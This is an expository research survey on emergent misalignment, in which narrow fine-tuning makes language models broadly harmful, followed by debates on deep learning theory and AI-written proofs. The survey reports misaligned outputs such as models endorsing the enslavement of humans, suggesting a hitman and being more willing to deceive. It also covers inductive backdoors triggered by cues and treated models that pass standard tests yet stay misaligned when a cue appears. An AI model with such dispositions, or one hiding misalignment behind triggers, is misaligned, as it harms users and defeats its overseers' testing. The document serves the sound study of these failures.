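Researchers can measure whether a language model gives harmful advice, and fine-tuning can change whether it does, even on topics that the new examples never mention. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. When users asked it about other things, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. This case is closer to the worry behind inner alignment than the earlier ones, because the examples did not specify how the model should behave on other topics, and it learned to behave harmfully.

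### Six thousand coding tasks

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. After training, the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

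They compared this model with three others:

- *Secure code*: the same 6,000 requests, answered with code that had no flaws.
- *Requested flaws*: the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asks for it, for example to teach a class.
- *Jailbroken*: a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests.

None of the three became misaligned in the same broad way. The second is the most informative because it kept the same code and changed only the reason for writing it. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters, as well as what it writes.

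The rate rose to about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and was close to zero for weaker models. It also depended heavily on the questions. On a separate set that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time and the jailbroken control about 5%, so the difference between them is less clear than on the eight questions.

The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Other training data can produce it in much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

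### Bad at one thing or bad in general

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or about everything. Both solutions fit the data equally well, and a test on new medical questions would not distinguish them.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on this work, Evans suggests that training rewards malice in one domain and nothing pushes the model to stay aligned in the others. This explains why the general solution is possible, but not why training prefers it, since nothing pushes the model away from the narrow solution either.

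Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general one. To get the narrow one, they added a penalty:

total loss = loss on the bad medical advice + λ × (change in the model's predictions on other topics)

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original model and those of the fine-tuned one. With this penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while staying mostly harmless elsewhere, so gradient descent can reach the narrow solution.

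They then borrowed the idea of efficiency from work on grokking, scaling the two weight changes to the same size and comparing the training loss each achieved. To measure stability, they added noise to each change and recorded how much the loss rose. The general solution was more efficient and more stable. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text, a result that *Follow the Gradient* (2026) counts as a third part of their explanation.

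The two-weight model from the earlier sections can show how a general solution might need smaller weights. Let w₁ affect how harmful the answers are on every topic, and w₂ only on medical questions. The harm score is 3w₁ + w₂ for a medical question and 3w₁ for any other. The factor of 3 reflects the assumption that the original model already has a strong general feature for harmfulness. Fine-tuning trains the model to score 2 on medical questions.

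| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Medical score | Score elsewhere | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4.00 |
| General | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Smallest norm | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.40 |

Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) reaches the last of these without weight decay, because every step moves the weights along (3, 1). If the factor were ⅓ instead of 3, the score elsewhere would be 0.2. How far the harm spreads therefore depends on the strength of a feature that existed before fine-tuning. More medical examples would change nothing, just as more ordinary levels would not have helped in CoinRun.

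Betley and colleagues found that turning off weight decay hardly affected the misalignment. An account based on the size of the weights can still fit this finding, because the example didn't need weight decay either, though real fine-tuning is more complicated.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution without adding a penalty. They trained one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules and found no run with a similar or lower training loss but clearly less harm on other questions. This fits the claim that ordinary training rarely finds the narrow solution, but the evidence is modest because they changed only the schedule.

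There may also be more than one general solution. Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets share nearly the same direction of misalignment in their internal activity. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice in one model, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. An efficiency measured for one kind of bad advice may therefore not apply to insecure code, where the effect was first found.

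### What pretraining contributes

Unlike the training examples in grokking, which contain the rule the model learns, a set of medical answers doesn't contain a rule for being harmful about cooking or politics. The model must already have something that connects them, most likely from pretraining.

Betley and colleagues tested whether a model must first be trained as an assistant for narrow fine-tuning to make it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned a model that had only been pretrained. It answered everything with code, so they embedded their questions in a programming task. The model gave misaligned answers more often than the assistant version did. Some of these answers were hard to classify, because a malicious line of code can be both insecure code and a sign of broader misalignment.

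It is less clear which part of the pretraining text matters. Writing about dangerous AI is an obvious candidate. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models whose pretraining data differed in its text about AI, including one trained on extra examples of aligned behaviour. Some were much less misaligned than others before the harmful fine-tuning, but afterwards all four showed emergent misalignment on each of three datasets. The general feature may come from text about harmful people, which none of these changes would remove.

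Part of the effect may also come from models forgetting some of their earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Good chemistry answers don't teach malice, so forgetting may explain the misalignment that the upvoted answers caused.

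*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on one behaviour can make a different behaviour, learned later, spread to more contexts. The same dataset can therefore have a broader effect on one model than on another, depending on how each was fine-tuned before.

Varma and colleagues measured efficiency in small networks trained from scratch by how large a circuit's weights must be. In fine-tuning, efficiency depends instead on how far the weights must move from their pretrained values. A solution that needs only a small change may also be quick to reach, which makes the efficiency and speed explanations of grokking harder to tell apart.

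The evidence is divided on whether models master the training task before they become misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that they do, and that stopping early usually prevents the harm while keeping over 90% of the task performance. In the model that Betley and colleagues followed, performance on the coding task kept improving after the misalignment began, and they doubt that early stopping is a simple remedy.

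### Bird names and the nineteenth century

Narrow fine-tuning can also have broad effects other than harm. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. On unrelated topics, it behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training examples fitted both "use old names for birds" and "answer as someone from that period would", and the model learned something close to the second.

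In another experiment, the training data were 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography. Each fact was harmless and none identified him on its own, so a filter that checks examples one at a time would have removed nothing. But the model combined the facts, took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

They also trained a model on the good aims of the Terminator in the second film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the first Terminator's bad aims, although no training example contained them.

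Besides "bad at one thing" and "bad in general", a fine-tuned model can learn something closer to "bad in general when a cue is present". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three ways to prevent or repair emergent misalignment: mixing in harmless data, fine-tuning on good behaviour afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model is less likely to show it unasked. All three could make the model look safe on standard tests, but when the prompt contained certain cues, the model was as broadly misaligned as an untreated one. The researchers warn that these cues are hard to list in advance.

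### Predicting how far the harm will spread

Before publishing the first results on insecure code, Betley and colleagues described their experiments to experts in a pre-registered survey. According to Turner and colleagues, the answers showed that the effect was highly unexpected. The experts knew what the training data would be and that gradient descent would fit it, but they did not know which solution training would produce.

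By 2026 researchers could predict parts of the effect. The methods differ in how much they need to know about the fine-tuned model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, predict harm on a new topic from harm on the training topic. They fine-tuned five models in many ways and found that the two rates lie close to a line:

probit(rate on new topic) = α + β × probit(rate on training topic)

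The probit of a percentage is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions is predicted to give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. A model that gives unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions is predicted to give them to 31% of questions about home repairs.

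When models are trained on medicine and tested on home repairs, the line accounts for 97% of the variation across them. Predictions for models left out of the fit are less accurate, with a median R² over all pairs of topics of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Weight decay and limits on the complexity of the update barely changed the line's slope, so they reduced harm elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less. Training only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice but made little difference for sycophancy, and nobody knows why. The method also requires fine-tuning the model first and measuring it on the training topic.

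Li and colleagues rank prompts by risk using only the original model. They recorded its internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 prompts from real users, and measured how far each user prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model was more harmful on the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is somewhat inflated, because they averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer in each case. A developer also can't use distance to predict whether the harm will be common, because it only ranks the prompts.

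The hardest task is to predict from the data and the original model whether a particular kind of misbehaviour will increase at all. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of more than 5,000 such questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Forecasters are scored by how often they give a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

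| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model about to be fine-tuned | 0.45 |
| Frontier language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| A language model trained on past cases | 0.68 |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 0.80 |

In their system, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly and broadly the dataset encourages misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often that misbehaviour appeared in past cases and how often the model showed it before fine-tuning. The test used models and datasets that were new to the system, but it covered only fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time and measured misbehaviour by multiple-choice answers. Using the ratings to filter real training data improved the models' multiple-choice answers, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

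Reading the data may also fail to reveal their effects when the signal isn't visible. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes datasets whose unintended effects neither frontier models nor human annotators could identify beforehand.

### An explanation without a forecast

None of these forecasts uses the efficiency of the two solutions. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency only after the effect was known and training had found both solutions, so it has so far explained an outcome only in hindsight. In grokking, by contrast, researchers used the same idea to predict that networks would lose a rule when trained on less data, before anyone had reported it.

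Researchers could run a comparable test by taking datasets that nobody has used for ordinary fine-tuning, training a narrow and a general solution for each, and using the efficiency of the two solutions to forecast which datasets will cause broad harm. The dataset in which users asked for insecure code would be a useful check, because broad harm should have no advantage there if the account is right. This would take more work than fine-tuning the models and checking them for broad harm, so it would be a test of the theory and not yet a practical tool.

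Someone would also have to decide what counts as the narrow solution. This seems easy for medical advice but harder for outdated bird names, where it took an experiment to show that a model could learn to act as if it were in the nineteenth century.

### Harmful answers and harmful goals

A model that gives harmful answers has a harmful disposition, at least on some prompts, but it doesn't necessarily have a harmful goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal, so they distinguish it from goal misgeneralization.

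The fine-tuned models' answers depend on small details more than they should if the models had a settled aim. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the average harm score of the answers could change by more than 50 points out of 100. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a difference in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model immediately. Li and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned models with ordinary ones instructed to be evil. The instructed models were not consistently worse on prompts close to the training data, so "the model became evil" is a poor description of what fine-tuning did.

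Besides voicing shocking opinions, the models trained on insecure code were more willing to deceive and did worse on a benchmark of ethical choices in text-based games. A disposition like this could do damage without any goal behind it, especially in a model that can run code or send messages.

The rate of misaligned answers does not fully describe even the disposition. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares fine-tuned models that give misaligned answers to the eight original questions at the same rate but differ in their patterns of misbehaviour. To find out whether a model has a goal, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether it chooses new actions that lead to the same result, as Langosco and colleagues did when they let their agents run through the wall.

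## Researchers who disagree about what theory lacks

Researchers can partly forecast how often a fine-tuned model will give harmful answers, but they don't yet have a theory that predicts whether it will pursue a harmful goal. They disagree about what such a theory would need. Some think theorists ask the wrong question, and others think they accept the wrong kind of answer. Still others think the main problem is that key concepts are undefined, that the structure of data is unknown, or that researchers rarely observe training itself. This disagreement matters in practice because AI systems now prove theorems in bulk, and more proofs would help with some of these problems much more than others.

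### The wrong metrics and objectives

Hoogland's 2023 post criticizes all three parts of the theory. He finds the theorems that networks can represent any function too general, because they don't limit how large the network must be. He finds the theorems meant to show why depth helps too specific, because they rely on contrived functions. He argues that generalization theory has only two tricks, uniform convergence and measuring how well a network tolerates noise. In his view, the second covers margins, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds, and it is an imperfect proxy for generalization. Wilson, who defends compression bounds, would dispute that. Hoogland is milder about optimization theory, but he questions the assumptions behind its guarantees and dismisses the tangent kernel.

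More broadly, he charges that bounds have become "political benchmarks", with theorists competing to publish better ones even though the bounds are vacuous for any system of interest. He would rather theorists explained what experimenters observe, such as double descent. He expected singular learning theory to do this because it examines the structure of individual models.

A commenter called interstice proposed a different standard, that a theory of deep learning should predict non-trivial properties of real networks, and argued that singular learning theory had achieved less by that standard than the tangent kernel that Hoogland derided. Another commenter, Ege Erdil, extended the criticism to the whole field, saying that its theories had mostly rationalized facts people already knew. Hoogland agreed that he had not yet presented enough evidence, and said that the post was only the first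 of six.

Neither commenter defended generalization bounds, so their replies don't rebut Hoogland's criticism of the old question. They do undermine the idea that asking a better question is enough to produce answers. Hoogland later helped use singular learning theory to explain why some transformers learn ridge regression and then lose it, but that test was qualitative and others had already noticed the pattern. The prediction that networks would lose a learned rule when trained on less data is much closer to what Erdil wanted, and it came from the simpler idea of circuit efficiency.

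### Averages in place of guarantees

Simon and colleagues object more to the form of the answers than to the old questions. A classical bound has to hold even in the worst case. In their programme, which they call learning mechanics, they aim to predict what typically happens and to check the prediction by experiment. They mainly predict coarse statistics, such as a network's average loss.

One of their best examples concerns the curvature of the training loss. Suppose that in one direction the loss near its lowest point is ½hw², where w is the distance from that point and h the curvature. The gradient is hw, so a step of gradient descent with step size η replaces w by

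(1 − ηh)w

If h is above 2/η, the factor in brackets is below −1, and w swings from side to side, further each time. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. A curvature of 190 gives a factor of −0.9 and the swings shrink, while 210 gives −1.1 and they grow.

Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at every step. The largest curvature of the loss rose during training until it reached about 2/η, where η is the step size, then hovered there. Damian and colleagues explained that training doesn't break down at that point because the weights' oscillations push them back towards flatter regions. Theorists can therefore predict the largest curvature of a large network's loss from the step size alone, without solving for the weights.

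But two networks trained with the same step size could both be at this limit even if one had learned a grammatical rule and the other a shortcut. Lawrence Chan made a similar objection in his review, writing that learning mechanics has no hope of understanding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, let alone of helping anyone audit it. He also thought that it had mostly explained phenomena that were already known. This second complaint applies even to the most famous regularity in the field, the steady fall in test loss as models and data grow. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can reliably calculate in advance how steep the fall will be.

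Dmitry Vaintrob answered Chan with a comparison to physics. People before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth could not have fully explained the sun with their tools, he argued, but abandoning those tools would have been a mistake because better theories grew out of them. Chan replied that physicists of that time already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced its energy. Deep learning theory has statistical regularities but, in his view, only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems. He still favours much more theoretical research, provided that researchers can name an insight in each new approach that the old ones lacked.

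Simon and colleagues concede part of Chan's point, writing that a mechanics of learning would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it. Simon and colleagues leave questions about meaning to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to identify the features and circuits inside trained networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology. Learning mechanics would help explain how circuits form.

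Some of the programme's founders have already predicted more than coarse statistics. Kunin predicted the order in which a network learns its waves, and Kamb predicted individual pictures pixel by pixel. Chan's objection therefore fits the programme as its founders define it better than it fits some of their best work. But Kunin knew the exact structure of the task and Kamb could use the training images directly, so it is uncertain how far such predictions can extend to language models.

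### Words without definitions

Asking which features and which algorithm a network will learn is better than asking how large its test error is, but nobody can yet state the better question exactly. Simon and colleagues say that formally defining features, circuits and mechanisms is still an open problem in their field. They say researchers agree only that feature learning requires at least that the network's internal activity on a given input change during training. They also ask whether networks minimize some kind of complexity, and if so, whether it is the length of the shortest program, the size of a circuit, the norm of the weights or something else.

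The spam filter shows why "feature" is hard to define. Let l be 1 if a message contains a link and 0 otherwise, and let s be 1 if the sender is unknown and 0 otherwise. Suppose two neurons store p = l + s and q = l − s. Neither neuron measures a property people have a word for, but the next layer can recover l exactly, because l = (p + q)/2. If a feature is whatever a single neuron measures, this network has no feature for links. If a feature is any weighted sum of neurons, the network has one, but 0.7l + 0.3s is then a feature too, as are infinitely many other mixtures.

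Interpretability researchers narrow this down with further assumptions, for instance that a real feature is active on only a few inputs. Simon and colleagues want theorists to work out when such assumptions hold. This is pressing because existing tools can find features that training did not create. Biderman and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that affect the output) gave plausible interpretations of networks with random weights. Some of the structure these tools find may come from the data or from researchers' expectations.

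One objection to this diagnosis is that sciences rarely start with finished definitions. Biderman and colleagues mention temperature, which one theory treats as a basic quantity and a deeper one explains by the movement of particles. Researchers studying grokking also made a correct prediction without a general definition of a circuit.

That approach works when researchers already have two solutions to compare. It is much harder to ask whether training will produce a harmful goal that nobody has thought of, because someone must first define what counts as a goal. The formal test that Langosco and colleagues proposed is a serious attempt at a definition, but it is feasible only in very small environments.

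### Whether the data or the learner needs explaining

One commenter on Chan's review drew the opposite lesson from the field's weak connection to frontier models. Theory had become quite impressive, he argued, so its failure to explain these models suggests that the missing complexity lies in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how a theorist could work this out from the three tasks' loss functions alone. A theory of fine-tuning would need a measure of this similarity to explain why training a model on bad medical advice affects its answers on one topic more than on another.

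The commenter relied on the *no-free-lunch theorems*, under which, roughly, no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. In the earlier example with the numbers 0 to 18, if all functions that fit the known points were equally likely, any guess about the output at 0 would have a 1 in 19 chance of being right. A learner can do better than that only if real tasks have some structure in common.

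Chan answered that the same theorems make the learner just as important, since a rock won't generalize from any amount of text. He also argued that if a theory of learning has been of little use in practice, that is no reason to expect more from a theory of data, and that there may be no adequate explanation of either kind. Simon and colleagues want both theories, and ask which few statistics of a dataset determine what a model learns from it.

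Some evidence suggests that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones. Biderman and colleagues describe experiments in which image classifiers first learned the differences between the averages of the categories, then how pixels vary together, and only later finer patterns. Language models similarly match the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples. This order suggests a bias toward simple patterns, but Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks are biased only toward common patterns, which happen to be simple in natural data.

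Researchers could test these explanations against each other by building a dataset in which a complicated pattern occurs far more often than a simple one, then seeing which the network learns first. The dispute over why image generators use small patches is a narrower version of the same problem.

### Watching the model during training

Biderman and colleagues think researchers focus too much on finished models. They borrow the film-making phrase "fix it in post" for the habit of training a model and patching its behaviour afterwards. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's bias.

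They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each of which requires the ones before it.

- *Predicting* a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins.
- *Intervening* during training when the model is heading towards something undesirable.
- *Designing* a training procedure that reliably produces a property chosen in advance.

Developers can already predict the training loss of a large model quite well from smaller ones. Research on memorization has begun to go beyond predicting loss. One team hypothesized that language models would be more likely to memorize text that appeared late in training. Its first experiments found no effect of order, but later work with better methods confirmed the hypothesis. Nobody can yet predict, without training a large model, which passages it will memorize. Researchers have also changed when a language model forms an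 internal representation of syntax, and found that this representation triggers a later jump in the model's grammatical ability.

Design is much further off. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the proportions that labour statistics record. Training on pictures with those proportions isn't enough, and no known training method produces the desired result.

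One difficulty with this programme is that observers have to know what to measure. Researchers derived the measures that revealed hidden progress during grokking from the finished network, and the loss did not show that the image-labeling transformers were ceasing to use their prompts. Biderman and colleagues also warn that success on their own ladder can mislead, because people can predict by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a recipe by trying many, without understanding why either works. Repeated measurement during training is an obvious improvement over testing only the final model for known behaviours such as harmful advice, but researchers need the missing definitions before they can measure a goal that nobody has described.

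### What cheap proofs would change

If theorists have been asking the wrong question, answering it faster should not help much. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, which an unreleased model had largely produced, grouped into 372 families of results. The company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

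Mathematicians are still checking these results. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, end of November 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

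At least one family has independent support. In *A Proof of the Most Informative Boolean Function Conjecture* (2026), researchers at Google and the Chinese University of Hong Kong worked with AI systems to prove an information theory conjecture that is also in OpenAI's collection, and Lean accepted their complete proof.

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that it is the statement they wanted. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. Five outside physicists accepted a later result on Yang–Mills theory because they had confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. According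 to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

People can therefore rely on a theorem without following its proof, as long as they understand what it states. For inner alignment, the difficult part is stating the theorem. A computer-checked theorem that some training method produces the intended goal would be only as good as its definition of a goal and its description of training.

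Little of OpenAI's release seems to concern learning theory. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, covers 103 of the 372 families, including 40 in theoretical computer science. No title on it mentions training neural networks or how well they generalize. The closest are about the memory and examples needed for a kind of regression, and about sampling from certain probability distributions. The remaining families could include something closer.

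Outside that release, AI systems have already contributed to the theory of optimization and learning, mostly on questions of the old kind. *Peppy* (Suh, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow for finding the tightest possible convergence guarantees and uses it to close several open problems. *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) studies how many function values an optimizer needs if it can't calculate gradients. That number grows at least roughly with the square of the dimension, and Kerger credits the solution to the AI model rather than to himself. Such questions suit AI systems because theorists had already stated them exactly.

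*How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) shows how much depends on how a problem is stated. The algorithm solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly picking one equation at random and adjusting its current guess to satisfy that equation. The researchers had reduced the question of how fast it converges to finding the largest exponent α for which a certain inequality holds. The algorithm would then need about 1/ε^(1/α) steps to reach an error of ε, and α = 1 would have settled the question.

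An AI system proved the inequality for a smaller exponent. It later turned out that no exponent above 0.753 is possible, so the AI's proof was nearly as good as it could be, and the obstacle was the humans' reduction of the original problem to this inequality. For an error of 0.001, leaving out constants, an exponent of 0.753 gives about 9,600 steps, compared with 1,000 for an exponent of 1. The researchers also gave the original problem to newer models, but later noticed a small loophole in their prompt, which left it slightly unclear whether a constant could depend on the size of the system.

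The best argument for making proofs easier to produce is that researchers can try more questions. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) began with a failed proof. In 2021, one of its authors tried to show that if the average loss over the whole source has a favourable shape, the loss on a finite sample does too. The team came to suspect that the sample could introduce false minima, but could not prove that either and left the work unpublished. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT to test the suspicion numerically. The results convinced them, and they found a proof with the model's help. In *Relatively Smart II* (2026), on learning from labeled and unlabeled examples, people likewise supplied the definitions and questions while GPT-5.6 helped with proofs, though several of its suggestions had serious flaws.

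The same could happen with definitions of a feature or a goal. Suppose one candidate definition in fifty leads to a useful theory. If a theorist needs a year to work out what follows from each, finding a good one takes fifty years on average. If AI systems reduce that work to a week per definition, the search takes about one year. Researchers would still need experiments to find out whether trained networks fit a definition, because proofs would only establish what follows from it.

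They would also have to keep telling each other which questions look promising. Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Researchers may respond by keeping good directions to themselves, which would especially hurt a field still looking for the right questions.

Whether people understand the results is a separate concern. A day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Biderman and colleagues fear that automated research of this kind could help people build models faster while the models' failures remain mysterious. Simon and colleagues add that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read, unless they trust the systems to police themselves.

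Some questions about solutions, such as Levine's coin problem, are already precise enough for an AI system to attempt. *VALG* (2026), which presents an AI system for machine learning theory research, cites another open problem from a 2026 conference, which asks whether the advantage of deep learning over linear models inherently depends on the distribution of the data. An answer to Levine's problem would predict behaviour outside the training data, and it wouldn't matter much whether a person or a machine found the proof.
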